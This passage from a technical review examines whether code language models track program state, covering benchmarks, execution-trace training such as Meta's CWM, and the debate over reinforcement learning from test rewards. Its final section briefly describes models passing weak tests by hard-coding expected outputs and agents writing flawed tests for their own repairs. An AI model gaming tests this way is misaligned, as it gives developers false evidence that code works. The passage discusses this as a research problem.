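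QwQ also seems to have had trouble with the written rules. It scored 7% with one notation and 71% with the other, although the programs and the new meanings were the same. Executing the programs takes about the same work in either notation, so most of the gap must come from how the model handled the rules. Even the ordinary rules could lower accuracy. When Qwen2.5 32B answered directly, it got 50% right without any rules in the prompt and 33% with them.

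All eleven models tested date from 2024 or 2025, so the low scores describe an older generation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost closed the gap on these programs, but the gap returned on longer ones. The benchmark includes 165 randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines. Gemini got the complete final state right for 73% of them without any rules in the prompt and 69% with the ordinary rules, but only 26% to 39% with swapped operators. GPT-5-mini fell from 51–57% to 14–17%.

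The scores under ordinary meanings are evidence against the strongest form of the sceptics' view. The programs are randomly generated, so they contain no known algorithm whose result a model could recall. The median run makes 86 assignments. A model that gets every variable right in most of these programs must be doing something close to execution, at least in its written reasoning.

The benchmark also required complete traces, with every intermediate state and the name of every rule applied. Only four models produced any correct traces, and the best got 35% right. With ordinary small-step rules, Gemini got 99% of the final states right but only 32% of the traces. A single misnamed rule makes a trace wrong, so the low trace scores don't show that the model lost track of the variables.

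In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested whether the length of the required answers caused the failures. Given the rules and a program, the model only has to judge whether the program runs successfully and, if not, which rule it breaks. The researchers took valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and inserted one of five errors, such as a division by zero or a `break` outside a loop. They also replaced the Caucasian Albanian characters with single-token symbols, because the characters took several tokens each and made the prompts longer.

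Open coding models still did especially poorly under changed meanings, and they got worse as programs grew more complex, so the required length of the answer can't be the whole explanation. But a model can spot some of these errors, including a misplaced `break`, just by reading the code, so the test measures rule-following better than state tracking. Marinov and colleagues tested only open models, so their results don't show how the leading commercial models of 2026 would do.

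### Values in real projects

Artificial rules are a severe test, but a sceptic can also point to ordinary code. Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 544 Python, 100 C and 100 Java projects from GitHub for *CodeSense*, ran tests on them, and recorded the values of variables at each statement. They used these traces to build about 4,500 questions. Some ask what value a statement or block of statements produces from a given input. Others ask how many times a loop runs, whether the program takes a branch, or whether two pointers in C refer to the same memory.

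The tests covered fourteen models from 2024 and early 2025. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got less than 30% of single C statements right, and no model exceeded 50% on single Python statements. For blocks of three statements, Claude's accuracy fell to about 20% in Python and below 10% in C. Accuracy was about 12% for working backwards from a small function's output to an input.

Models' results on different kinds of question fit the view that they match patterns instead of executing code. Models predicted the effect of assigning a constant more accurately than the effect of arithmetic or calls to other functions. They also predicted the number of passes through a loop more accurately than the values after it, and Roy and colleagues note that a line such as `for i in range(100)` states the number. Similarly, `p = q` is a strong hint that two pointers refer to the same memory. However, when Roy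 and colleagues inspected wrong predictions for values in loops, they found no tendency for models to copy constants from the code.

Low accuracy on these questions doesn't always mean that a model failed to track state. To predict what a library function returns, a model has to know what the function does, which the surrounding code may not show. Adding the functions' definitions to the prompt helped little, but understanding an unfamiliar definition is a separate task. The scoring also counted only exact matches. Models did better when they could answer with a range of values, provided the prompt included three worked examples.

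The models also sampled their answers at a fairly high randomness setting, which can produce a wrong answer even when a model assigns the highest probability to the correct value. Because the models are at least a year and a half old, their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do on real code.

### What a wrong answer shows about hidden states

These tests all measure answers, but the dispute is partly about what happens inside the model. A model that answers wrongly may never have computed the value, or it may have computed the value but failed to state it. Probe results in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* suggested the latter for some wrong answers.

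Without any rules in the prompt, Qwen2.5 32B got 50% of the hand-adapted programs in PLSemanticsBench right when it answered directly and 81% when it first reasoned in writing. The weights were the same, so missing knowledge of how code runs can't explain many of its errors when answering directly. Most likely, the model needed more steps of computation than a direct answer allows. In one of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's examples, GPT-5.2 was asked for the largest product obtainable from −4, −5 and −4. It answered 80, then worked out in its explanation that the product of all three numbers is −80.

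The pattern of errors is more informative than their number. If a model consistently gives 9 instead of −1 in the swapped program, its answers depend on the old meaning of the symbols, whatever its hidden states contain. If its answers change when only the names in a program change, the names influence the result. Either finding shows that the model doesn't always answer by a general, reliable method of execution, but it may still represent program state some of the time, or represent it while a competing habit determines the answer.

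Success is just as ambiguous. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with swapped operators, but it could reason in writing before it answered, so the result shows only that it can execute unfamiliar rules when it writes out the steps.

### Older studies of syntax and data flow

Researchers looked for program structure inside code models well before they looked for the values of variables. Several studies, including one by Troshin and Chirkova in 2022, trained probes to test what the models encode about a program's syntax and meaning, and they generally concluded that the models learned both. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small and of older designs.

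Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) challenged that conclusion in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*. They examined models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters, including CodeBERT, CodeT5 and CodeGen, on 3,000 Python programs. For each program, they drew up two sets of links between tokens, one based on the program's grammar and the other on its data flow, which is how values pass from one variable to another. For instance, in `p = k` the value of `p` comes from `k`, and in `s = s + i * i` the new `s` is computed from the old `s` and `i`.

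They then checked how many of these links appeared in the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. Earlier studies had counted only weights above 0.3, which excluded more than 99.5% of all weights. The attention heads that scored best at that threshold often linked each token only to the next. With a threshold of 0.05, the best head in a layer recovered at most about 40% of the grammatical links and 55% of the data-flow links. These figures cover only one head per layer, so they don't show that the model lacked the rest of the information.

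The models linked keywords and punctuation to one another, and names to other names, but largely failed to link the two groups. Hidden states also did not clearly distinguish names with different roles, such as a function's name and its parameters. Larger models and models fine-tuned for particular tasks encoded fewer of these relations. Anand and colleagues suggest that these gaps could explain why code models performed poorly on real-world tasks.

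Neither kind of link is program state. The new `s` depends on the old `s` and `i` in every run of the sum of squares, whatever `n` is. A model could encode that dependence perfectly without computing the value 5. It could also answer 5 from memory, with no encoding of the dependence.

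## The view that models should be trained on execution traces

If code models often fail to follow a program as it runs, one remedy is to train them on records of running programs. Meta's team argues for this in *CWM*. Developers usually treat code like any other text in pre-training. The team considers this insufficient because programmers have to understand what code does as well as what it looks like. Programmers know how a line changes the local variables and can predict how an edit to a large project will affect its output. Developers who try to teach models these skills usually wait until the last stages of training. Meta's team wanted to start earlier, so that the model would already know how programs behave when reinforcement learning began. They expected this to help with testing and debugging as well as writing code.

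Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026), in *CodeAlchemy*, make a similar argument using the line `x = foo(y)`. A model trained on many such lines learns their syntax, but the text doesn't show which values `x` takes or which branches run inside `foo`. Gupta et al. sometimes conclude that next-token prediction teaches syntax but not semantics, which is hard to reconcile with Jin and Rinard's results on Karel. Elsewhere they say only that source text provides a sparse signal about semantics. This milder claim is compatible with the Karel experiment, where every program came with five examples of what it does.

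Gupta and colleagues offer TraceEval as evidence, a test of 1,050 programs in 14 languages. The model has to predict everything that a program reports about its own state during a run. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, got the whole record right for 5.6% of the programs when it could not use tools. This figure understates the model's ability, because a record can run to 300 lines and one wrong value makes the whole record count as wrong. Gupta and colleagues also chose difficult programs. In each language, they excluded the programs on which smaller open models had failed almost completely, then kept the 75 on which those models had done worst.

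### Predicting the next state

A world model predicts how an environment changes when something acts on it. Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam (2026), in *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, a survey of alternatives to standard code models, write this as

$$s' \sim p(s' \mid s, a),$$

where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The model assigns a probability to each possible s′. A *code world model* applies the idea to programs. It is a model trained to predict the next program or environment state from the current state and an action, such as an executed line. In the third pass of the sum-of-squares loop, s is {i = 2, s = 1}, the action is the line `s = s + i * i`, and s′ is {i = 2, s = 5}.

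Plotkin's rules describe the same transition and derive the next store with certainty, whereas a code world model has to learn the transition from examples.

CWM is an ordinary autoregressive model, which generates text one token at a time from left to right, and it is trained on execution traces written out as text. Those who favor training on traces therefore use the same training objective as those who think code text is enough, and the two sides disagree about the training data. Maharaj and colleagues, however, group code world models with alternatives to autoregressive models.

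An interpreter can compute execution traces exactly and with very little computation. Meta's team trains a network to predict them partly because they expect a model that has learned what lines of code do to write better code. They also hope that such a model could trace code that cannot run. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, add that a network can work backwards from a state to inputs that could have produced it. If the code cannot run, however, nobody can check a predicted trace against a real one.

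Some researchers use the term "code world model" in an unrelated sense, for a program that simulates an environment such as a board game. Running the program, which is often written by a language model, produces the next state of the game. In this report, the term means a neural network that models how code behaves when it runs.

### Earlier trace formats

Researchers have trained neural networks to simulate programs since at least 2014, at first with architectures designed for the purpose. According to Beck and colleagues, Nye and colleagues began using language models of the current type for this task in 2021. They trained models to write out the lines of a Python function that ran and its intermediate states, a method they called scratchpad tracing. For `f(3)`, such a model would write each value of `s` before it answered 5. Scratchpad tracing worked better than predicting the output directly.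 In 2023, Liu and colleagues trained small models called CodeExecutor on a large set of traces, progressing from easy programs to harder ones.

According to Gupta and colleagues, two projects in 2024 moved from bare program states to explanations in words. NExT based written reasoning on the values of variables at executed lines, in order to repair faulty programs. SemCoder learned from monologues that explain the execution of a single Python function, including its states.

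Armengol-Estapé and colleagues returned to explicit states in 2025 and compared several ways of writing them. One choice was whether to record the state after each line or after each of the smaller instructions into which Python translates the line. For `s = s + i * i`, a trace by instruction would separate the multiplication from the addition, while a trace by line gives only the new value of `s`. Another choice was whether to list all the states in order or to have the model keep a single state and update it. They found that the second method, a "dynamic scratchpad", made predictions more accurate. Several members of the group then worked on CWM, which nevertheless lists the states in order, one frame per line.

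### How Meta recorded the runs

Python has a built-in mechanism for recording a run, which debuggers also use. A developer registers a function, and the interpreter calls it whenever the program enters a function, reaches a new line, returns or raises an exception. Each call passes in the type of event and the current stack frame, which holds the running function's local variables and the current line. Beck and colleagues, all of whom also contributed to CWM, used this mechanism to record their data, and CWM's traces consist of the same kinds of events.

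Most of CWM's traces come from single functions. Meta's team collected Python functions from online sources and generated inputs for them, partly by fuzzing (trying many semi-random inputs) and partly by prompting the language model Llama 3 70B. They traced more than 120 million functions this way.

To get longer programs, the team also had a Llama model write Python solutions to programming contest problems, and kept a balance of correct and incorrect ones. Incorrect solutions are just as useful here because they run by the same Python rules. The team dropped runs of more than 10,000 line events and traces larger than a megabyte, which left 70,000 traces of 33,000 solutions.

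For realistic code, Meta's team used the tests that developers write for their own projects. These are difficult to run automatically because every project needs particular software installed, so the team packaged each project as a Docker image, a self-contained environment that can run on any suitable machine. They built more than 35,000 images, some with an AI agent that read the project's instructions and some by rerunning the project's automated build scripts. They then traced the tests of more than 21,000 images, including some older versions of the code.

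The team split the traces of these tests into episodes of one function each. When the function called another, they randomly either kept the inner steps in the trace or moved them to a separate episode. If the inner steps are missing, the model must predict the effect of the whole call in one step, so the size of a step varies across the data.

The records cover local variables but leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to a file. Two runs with identical recorded states can therefore continue differently.

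### The format on a short function

A CWM trace begins with the source code and a comment that marks where the trace starts. A series of frames follows, each with a marker for the type of event: call, line, return or exception. Call and line frames give the local variables and then the source line, while return and exception frames give the line and then the value that it returned or the exception that it raised. Two dots replace any value that has not changed since the previous frame. A trace of `f(3)` in this format has eleven frames:

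| Frame | Event | `n` | `s` | `i` | Source line | Returned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | call | 3 | | | `def f(n):` | |
| 2 | line | .. | | | `s = 0` | |
| 3 | line | .. | 0 | | `for i in range(n):` | |
| 4 | line | .. | .. | 0 | `s = s + i * i` | |
| 5 | line | .. | .. | .. | `for i in range(n):` | |
| 6 | line | .. | .. | 1 | `s = s + i * i` | |
| 7 | line | .. | 1 | .. | `for i in range(n):` | |
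| 8 | line | .. | .. | 2 | `s = s + i * i` | |
| 9 | line | .. | 5 | .. | `for i in range(n):` | |
| 10 | line | .. | .. | .. | `return s` | |
| 11 | return | | | | `return s` | 5 |

Each frame shows the variables' values just before its line runs, so the effect of a line appears in the next frame. Frame 8 contains the line that adds 4 to `s`, and the new value, 5, appears in frame 9.

The formula for a world model takes the action as given. In an execution trace, the program and its state determine which line runs next, and CWM learns to predict that line as well. After frame 9, the loop has no numbers left, so the model has to write `return s` instead of starting another pass. The correct line depends on `n`, whose value appears in the trace only once, eight frames earlier.

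The dots keep traces short, but much of the text then requires little calculation. Of the 25 entries for variables in this trace, 18 are dots. In frame 5, a dot stands for the result of 0 + 0 × 0, so a model that ignored the line would still write the correct mark. CWM reproduces about 96% of the states in such traces exactly, but that figure includes many easy entries like these.

Each frame begins with its event marker, so a user can also write the marker for a return immediately after the call, which makes CWM give the returned value without writing the states in between. The same model can therefore answer both small-step and big-step questions.

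### Traces in ordinary language

Meta's team worried that a strict format might not carry over to other tasks, since models usually reason about code in ordinary language. They had another model, Qwen3 32B, rewrite recorded traces as step-by-step explanations. These can skip repetitive passes through a loop or include the reason a step matters, such as keeping a data structure in order. The team discarded any explanation that ended with the wrong output and kept about 75 million. The filter didn't check intermediate states, so some explanations may contain errors there that don't affect the result.

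Two of the team's examples show what each style is good at. One function contains the line

```python
i = max(sequence.index(value) - len(sequence) // 3, 0)
```

For the sequence "hosu" and the value "o", the index is 1 and the length divided by 3, rounded down, is also 1, so `i` is 0. In trace format, CWM had to produce the result of the whole line at once and wrote 1. In ordinary language, it calculated the parts separately and got 0. For a loop that inserted elements into the list it was using, the trace was correct and the written reasoning was wrong. The team cited these cases as a reason to combine the two styles, although two selected examples can't show how often either style fails.

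### Learning from software agents

Meta's team also applied the idea to entire software projects by having language models act as agents that fix faults in projects stored as Docker images. An agent could create, edit and view files or run commands, and each action returned text such as an error message or test results. The team recorded 3 million of these sequences of actions and results, called trajectories, using about 10,000 images from 3,150 projects. They excluded every project that appears in SWE-bench, a common test of how well agents fix real software.

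In 55% of the trajectories, the agent worked on a fault that a developer had reported and fixed. In the rest, the team had deliberately damaged working code, for instance by deleting part of a function, swapping two variables or replacing an operator, and had checked that this made a test fail. If they changed `i * i` to `i + i` in the sum of squares, `f(3)` would return 6. When the agent ran a test that expected 5, the reply would show the mismatch. A model trained on this trajectory has to predict that reply, and it can only get the 6 right by working out what the damaged function does or by finding the value earlier in the trajectory.

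The environment's state is much harder to define in this setting than in a Python trace. It includes every file and running process, and the computer's replies reveal only a small part of it, so the model has to predict the next reply from everything it has seen so far. The team kept both failed and successful trajectories to teach the model how the environment responds. They removed near-duplicates, because agents often repeat the same sequence of actions in a project.

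A third, smaller example of the same principle in the mid-training data came from Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. The team included records of the state of a proof, the step taken and the state that followed.

### What follows mid-training

Execution data made up 30% of the mid-training mixture, or about 1.5 trillion tokens if the share was measured in tokens, as such shares usually are. General code made up another 40%. The remaining 30% consisted of the kinds of data used in pre-training, which the team found essential for maintaining performance on standard tests. They also increased the longest text the model could process from about 8,000 to 131,000 tokens, since long traces and agent trajectories would not otherwise fit.

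The later stages contain much less data about execution. About 30% of the fine-tuning data repeats the mid-training mixture so that the model retains what it learned there. The rest consists of instructions with good responses, worked reasoning and records of successful software repairs. If the team sampled the mid-training mixture evenly, traces and trajectories made up about 9% of the fine-tuning data.

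The repair records came from earlier versions of the model. The 3 million agent trajectories had not prepared the model for the exact format the team used in reinforcement learning, and early versions made so many formatting errors that they could hardly complete a task. The team trained a version with reinforcement learning, selected its best repairs, added them to the fine-tuning data and started again, three times in all.

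The final stage of reinforcement learning began with 40% software repairs, 40% contest problems and 20% mathematics. The reward depended on whether the code passed its tests or the answer was correct. CWM received no reward for stating a variable's value correctly, so its only direct training in predicting states during this stage came from repeated fine-tuning data, which made up a third of the batches and had a reduced weight.

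The finished model's abilities reflect all of these stages, so its scores alone can't show what the traces contributed. Meta's team compared smaller models trained with and without traces and found that traces greatly improved output prediction but not software repair.

### Skipping ahead and stepping back

Beck and colleagues changed the action instead of the state. In their format, the action is a debugger command, and the model predicts the state in which the program would next pause. They chose this because programmers usually use a debugger to pause at a chosen line, look at the variables and move on, and rarely go through a run line by line.

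The training data comes from recordings like those used for CWM. Each run is arranged as a tree in which the states inside a called function branch off from the line that called it. Sampled commands then move through the tree. "Step into" goes to the next recorded state, "step over" skips the states inside a call, and "step return" jumps to the end of the current function. A breakpoint jumps to the next time a given line runs. With a breakpoint at `return s`, the model would have to predict i = 2 and s = 5 directly from the call `f(3)`. One recording can produce many such training examples, with jumps of different lengths.

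They also reversed the tree so that the model learns to predict earlier states from later ones. Often several earlier states are possible. If the sum-of-squares function returns 0, `n` could be 0, 1 or any negative number. The model is meant to learn how likely each possibility is, which a debugger that replays a recorded run cannot do. Beck and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on this data, and it predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for each of the main forward commands.

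### CodeTrace

CWM's traces cover only Python. To cover 14 languages, Gupta and colleagues built a corpus called CodeTrace. They did not rely on each language's debugging tools. Instead, they had a language model rewrite programs so that they report their own state:

1. They selected 4 million source files that had scored at least 7 out of 10 for quality.
2. The language model rewrote each file to give the same result every time and inserted 15 to 25 statements that print a line about the program's state. Each line gives the type of event, its location in the code and the relevant values. The events include entering or leaving a function, changing a variable, taking a branch and going through a loop.
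3. The model also wrote three to five tests for each file, chosen to produce traces with different structures.
4. Gupta and colleagues ran every program three times in an isolated environment and discarded those that printed nothing or gave different traces.

This left 1.3 million programs with their traces, a total of 7.4 billion tokens. The programs use 5,430 software libraries, so the traces also show how common library functions behave. Gupta and colleagues report that they discarded about 75% of the files, but keeping 1.3 million of 4 million would mean discarding only about two-thirds.

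The traces come from actual runs, but the programs are no longer quite the ones developers wrote. A language model also selected what to record, whereas CWM's traces include every local variable at every line.

The gaps between the reports make the task different. Gupta and colleagues asked for conditions that are hard to guess, such as a report only when a sum has risen by more than 500 since the last one. If the sum-of-squares function had such a condition, `f(20)` would run its loop twenty times but report only four times, when `s` reached 506, 1,015, 1,785 and 2,470. In CWM's format, the model could read the previous value of `s` from the text before each addition. Here the text omits the other sixteen passes, so a model that predicts the trace directly has to account for them without writing them down.

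## Two views of rewards from passing tests

Training on traces gives a model recorded states to predict, but a test reward, like the one for code in CWM's final training stage, depends only on whether the finished program passes its tests. Researchers call training with such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a computer can check the answers. *RLPF* (2026), which adds rewards for fast code, notes that most reinforcement learning on code still only separates correct programs from incorrect ones. Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn to track program state from these rewards.

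### From test results to token probabilities

Suppose a model has to write the sum-of-squares function from a description, and the tests check that `f(3)` is 5 and `f(4)` is 14. One training step goes as follows:

1. The model samples a group of programs, say eight, for the same description.
2. A computer runs the tests. A program that passes all of them gets a reward of 1, and any other program gets 0.
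3. The training algorithm turns each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better the program did than the rest of its group.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights. Tokens in programs with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in programs with a negative advantage become less likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a common choice of algorithm. For a group of G programs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of program i is

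$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If two of the eight programs pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing program has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing program has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If only one program passes, its advantage is about +2.65 and each of the others has about −0.38, so a rare success has a stronger effect.

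The advantages in a group add up to zero. If all eight programs begin with `s = 0`, the upward and downward pushes on that line roughly cancel, so the update mainly affects the places where the programs differ. If the passing programs continue with `range(n)` and the failing ones with `range(n + 1)`, which makes `f(3)` return 14, the update makes `range(n)` more likely and `range(n + 1)` less likely. The method is crude because every token in a program gets the same advantage. A failing program may contain the correct line `s = s + i * i` after its faulty loop header, and the update makes that line less likely there too.

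When all eight programs fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The standard deviation is also zero, which implementations have to handle separately. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, about 92% of its groups of eight contain no success. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) gives this as the reason for starting from a capable model, since training can't begin when nearly every sample fails to compile and the rewards are uniformly zero.

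Partial credit is one way to avoid this problem. In *ExecVerify* (2026), the reward for writing code is the share of tests that a program passes, again with eight programs per problem. A program that passes one of two tests then has an advantage over one that passes neither, even if no program in the group is correct.

### Rewards and feedback

Running a program can also produce feedback, such as an error message, which the model reads while it works on a problem. A reward, by contrast, changes the model's weights afterwards and never appears in its text.

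*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) combined the two. The model had up to three attempts at a programming contest problem. Each attempt was run on a few public tests. If it failed, the errors and wrong outputs were added to the conversation and the model tried again. The reward was +1 if the final program passed both the public tests and a set of private ones, and −1 if it failed any test, with a penalty of 0.2 for any response without valid code. Instead of GRPO, *RLEF* used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward rather than a group average.

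After training, Llama 3.1 70B solved 40.1% of test problems within three attempts, up from 27.5%, and the 8-billion-parameter version solved 16.0%, up from 10.5%. To check that the models used the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with feedback on a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired far fewer of their errors.

The 8-billion-parameter model improved only when it could read feedback. With three independent attempts and no feedback, it solved 9.7% of the problems after training, compared with 11.8% before. The reward had evidently made it better at repairing programs but no better at writing them unaided. This matters for program state because feedback can include the result of a run. Given a message that `f(3)` returned 14 instead of 5, the model still has to find the cause but no longer has to work out the value.

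Feedback can help without any training. *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) let small models revise their programs after reading error messages. This raised the share of problems that Llama 3.2 3B solved in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, from 46.7% to 57.3%. The revisions fixed many errors that the message identified directly, such as an undefined name, but rarely fixed programs that ran and gave the wrong answer, where knowing the intermediate values would help most.

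### The case that rewards strengthen state tracking

The first view, like the case for learning from code text, assumes that a model writes better lines if it can predict what the variables will hold, but next-token prediction puts little weight on this. A program with `range(n + 1)` in place of `range(n)` matches the original at almost every token, so its training error is nearly as low, but its test reward falls from 1 to 0. A program can also use any variable names and any kind of loop and still earn the reward, as long as it gives the right results.

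The model also learns from programs it wrote itself, including typical mistakes of its own that a collection of other people's code may not contain. The update also changes weights that the model uses for every program. If an internal computation of `s` helped the model choose the right loop header, making that choice more likely should strengthen the computation, which could then help on other problems.

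If this is right, the benefits should carry over to tasks outside the training data, and some do. After Gehring and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model on contest problems, its score with feedback rose from 75.0% to 80.4% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and from 70.2% to 72.2% on the similar MBPP+.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports wider transfer with a stricter reward. The reward comes from a program verifier instead of tests. The verifier checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification for all inputs. Training raised the model's score on DafnyBench, a benchmark in the verification language Dafny, from 66.1% to 93.5%. The model also improved on three sets of problems it had not trained on, including one in a proof language new to it.

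A habit tied to one language would not transfer like this. But the paper suggests that the model learned a way of working with a verifier, which gives explanations along with its verdicts. The gains could come from better use of those explanations, without any better representation of program state.

### The case that rewards select among existing programs

The second view is that training shifts probability toward good programs that the model could already produce. GRPO can make a program more likely only if the model has already sampled it, and a problem the model never solves produces no signal.

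Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, that reinforcement learning keeps a language model close to what it knew before. The model can search the space of possible texts only because pre-training has taught it which ones are plausible, and texts far from those are almost always nonsense and earn no reward. Systems such as AlphaGo Zero discovered new strategies through reinforcement learning, but Go offers far fewer choices.

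To test this, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, it solves it at least once in k independent attempts with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and pass@k is the average over all problems. Researchers usually estimate it from a larger number of samples. If c of n samples pass, the estimate for that problem is

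$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With two passes in eight samples, the estimated pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. At k = 1, the measure gives average accuracy, and at large k it shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.1, and after training the probabilities are 0.9 and 0:

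| Attempts (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

Pass@1 has tripled, but the model can no longer solve a problem it could previously solve given repeated attempts. With five or more attempts, the original model does better. Researchers call the point where the pass@k curves cross a *crossover*.

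Yue and colleagues found crossovers on every benchmark they tried, with models from several families. In one mathematics experiment, they measured a model at several stages of training. Its pass@1 on held-out problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

For code, they tested two models trained with test rewards, CodeR1 (7 billion parameters) and DeepCoder (14 billion), and reported the same pattern as in mathematics. In one stretch of LiveCodeBench, CodeR1's starting model solved 23 problems and CodeR1 solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

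They also found that the original model assigned high probability to a trained model's answers, though they compared only 16 answers from each model to each of two mathematics problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning stayed ahead of its base model at every k. That reasoning comes from outside the model, as execution traces do, so even if the second view is right about rewards, training on traces may not have the same limit.

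### Are the crossovers real?

One reply is that the training runs were too short. Liu and colleagues made this argument in 2025 with ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that each side describes part of a two-stage process, in which a model's range may shrink and then expand. It recommends longer training that updates the model only on the worse samples in each group. Ordinary GRPO reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including faulty code that the model wrote first and then corrected.

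Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, questions whether the crossovers in the published curves are real. The results at large k depend on the few problems that one model solves and the other doesn't, so chance can easily make two curves cross. Yang therefore required statistical evidence of both an early gain and a later loss on the same problems. Of nine public models tested under the usual limits on answer length, only one narrowly met this standard, and it no longer did after correction for the number of tests. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence.

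Length limits also distorted the comparison. An answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong, and this usually happened more often to the original models. Yang therefore repeated the test on 1,060 mathematics competition problems with a generous limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepScaleR and ProRL, now showed clear crossovers, while two 7-billion-parameter models didn't. ProRL led its original model by 11.4 points at one attempt but trailed it by 2.1 points at 128, so its longer training had not prevented a small loss.

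The loss was also concentrated in very few problems. ProRL never solved 33 of the problems that its base model had solved at least once in 128 attempts, and it solved about 11 that the base model had not. The base model solved two problems in 14 of 128 attempts each, but ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. On problems they no longer solved, the trained models usually finished their answers normally, and they gave the same wrong answer in more than half of their attempts at a typical problem.

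DeepScaleR also lost 33 problems. None of the 1,060 problems had been in its training data, so its gains and losses must both be side effects of training on other problems. Both views have to account for the fact that training changes more than the probabilities of the answers that earned a reward, and that these changes don't help everywhere.

There is less evidence on code. Yang tested DeepScaleR and ProRL on 542 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, both did better than their base model at one attempt, and the results did not establish that the base model overtook them with more attempts. With a limit of 2,000, both did significantly worse than the base model at every number of attempts up to 64, because more than 60% of their answers were cut off.

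Yang didn't retest CodeR1 or DeepCoder, so the code results of Yue and colleagues still stand, but they come from small samples. In the listed range of LiveCodeBench problems, CodeR1 lost four and gained one. If each of those five changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. The full LiveCodeBench comparison used 279 problems, but Yang estimates that detecting a small crossover can take thousands.

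Two other studies found gains on code at every number of attempts they report. In *RLEF*, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 12.6 points above its starting point with 3 attempts, but only 4.2 points above it with 100 attempts, of which it could submit ten. Gehring and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to less varied output.

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained an agent to fix faults in real software, first on examples and then with GRPO. The largest part of the reward was for passing the benchmark's tests, and a smaller part was for writing good tests. On 270 SWE-bench faults held out of training, GRPO raised pass@1 from 35.2% to 43.0% and pass@8 from 51.1% to 60.7%.

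Eight attempts are too few to decide between the views. If training only raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.05 to 0.2, pass@8 for that problem rises from 0.34 to 0.83, even though the model could already solve it. Another of their results fits the second view better, because the benefit of the reward depended on what the model could already do. The same reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by only 4.0 points when applied directly to the original model, about half as much as when it followed training on examples.

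*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that if different problems call for different strategies, and each strategy works only on its own problems, then every update that raises pass@1 makes the model worse at some problem. A crossover follows only under a further condition. The trade-off can disappear if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. Proponents of the first view could say that tracking program state is such a strategy, since it helps with any program, but the theorem doesn't show whether training finds it.

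### What pass rates leave open

Even a definitive result on crossovers would not show what happens inside the model. Suppose the original model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, by trying many variants of a loop until one happens to be right. After training, it solves the problem nine times out of ten because it now works out the final value of `s`. Measured by pass@k at large k, the original model could already solve the problem, even though training has improved its representation of state. A model could also solve fewer problems at large k because its programs have become more alike, with no change in how well it tracks their variables.

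Pass rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to program state. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the original models in Yang's comparison, left 78% of its answers unfinished. After reinforcement learning, two versions of it left only 2% to 3% unfinished, and their pass@1 was 26 and 42 points higher. Much of that gain may have come from learning to finish their answers.

To find out whether rewards change the representation, researchers have to compare hidden states before and after training, for instance with probes. They can also reward or train knowledge of execution directly, as in CodeRL+, which *RLPF* describes as supplementing the pass-or-fail reward with a signal about what code does when it runs.

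### When tests accept wrong programs

Both views assume that passing programs are correct, but a test suite checks only some inputs. If the only test for the sum of squares were that `f(1)` is 0, a program that always returns 0 would pass, and so would one that adds `i + i` instead of `i * i`. GRPO would give these programs the same advantage as a correct one. A model with access to the expected results can also hard-code them, for example by returning 5 whenever `n` is 3. Neither method requires the model to track program state.

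Mohsin and colleagues documented how unreliable tests can be when an agent writes them for its own repairs. If the agent has misunderstood the fault, its test is likely to contain the same misunderstanding. The researchers ran such tests on a fixed collection of correct and incorrect repairs. Before reinforcement learning, only 26.8% of the repairs that passed were correct, though this figure depends partly on how many incorrect repairs the collection contained.

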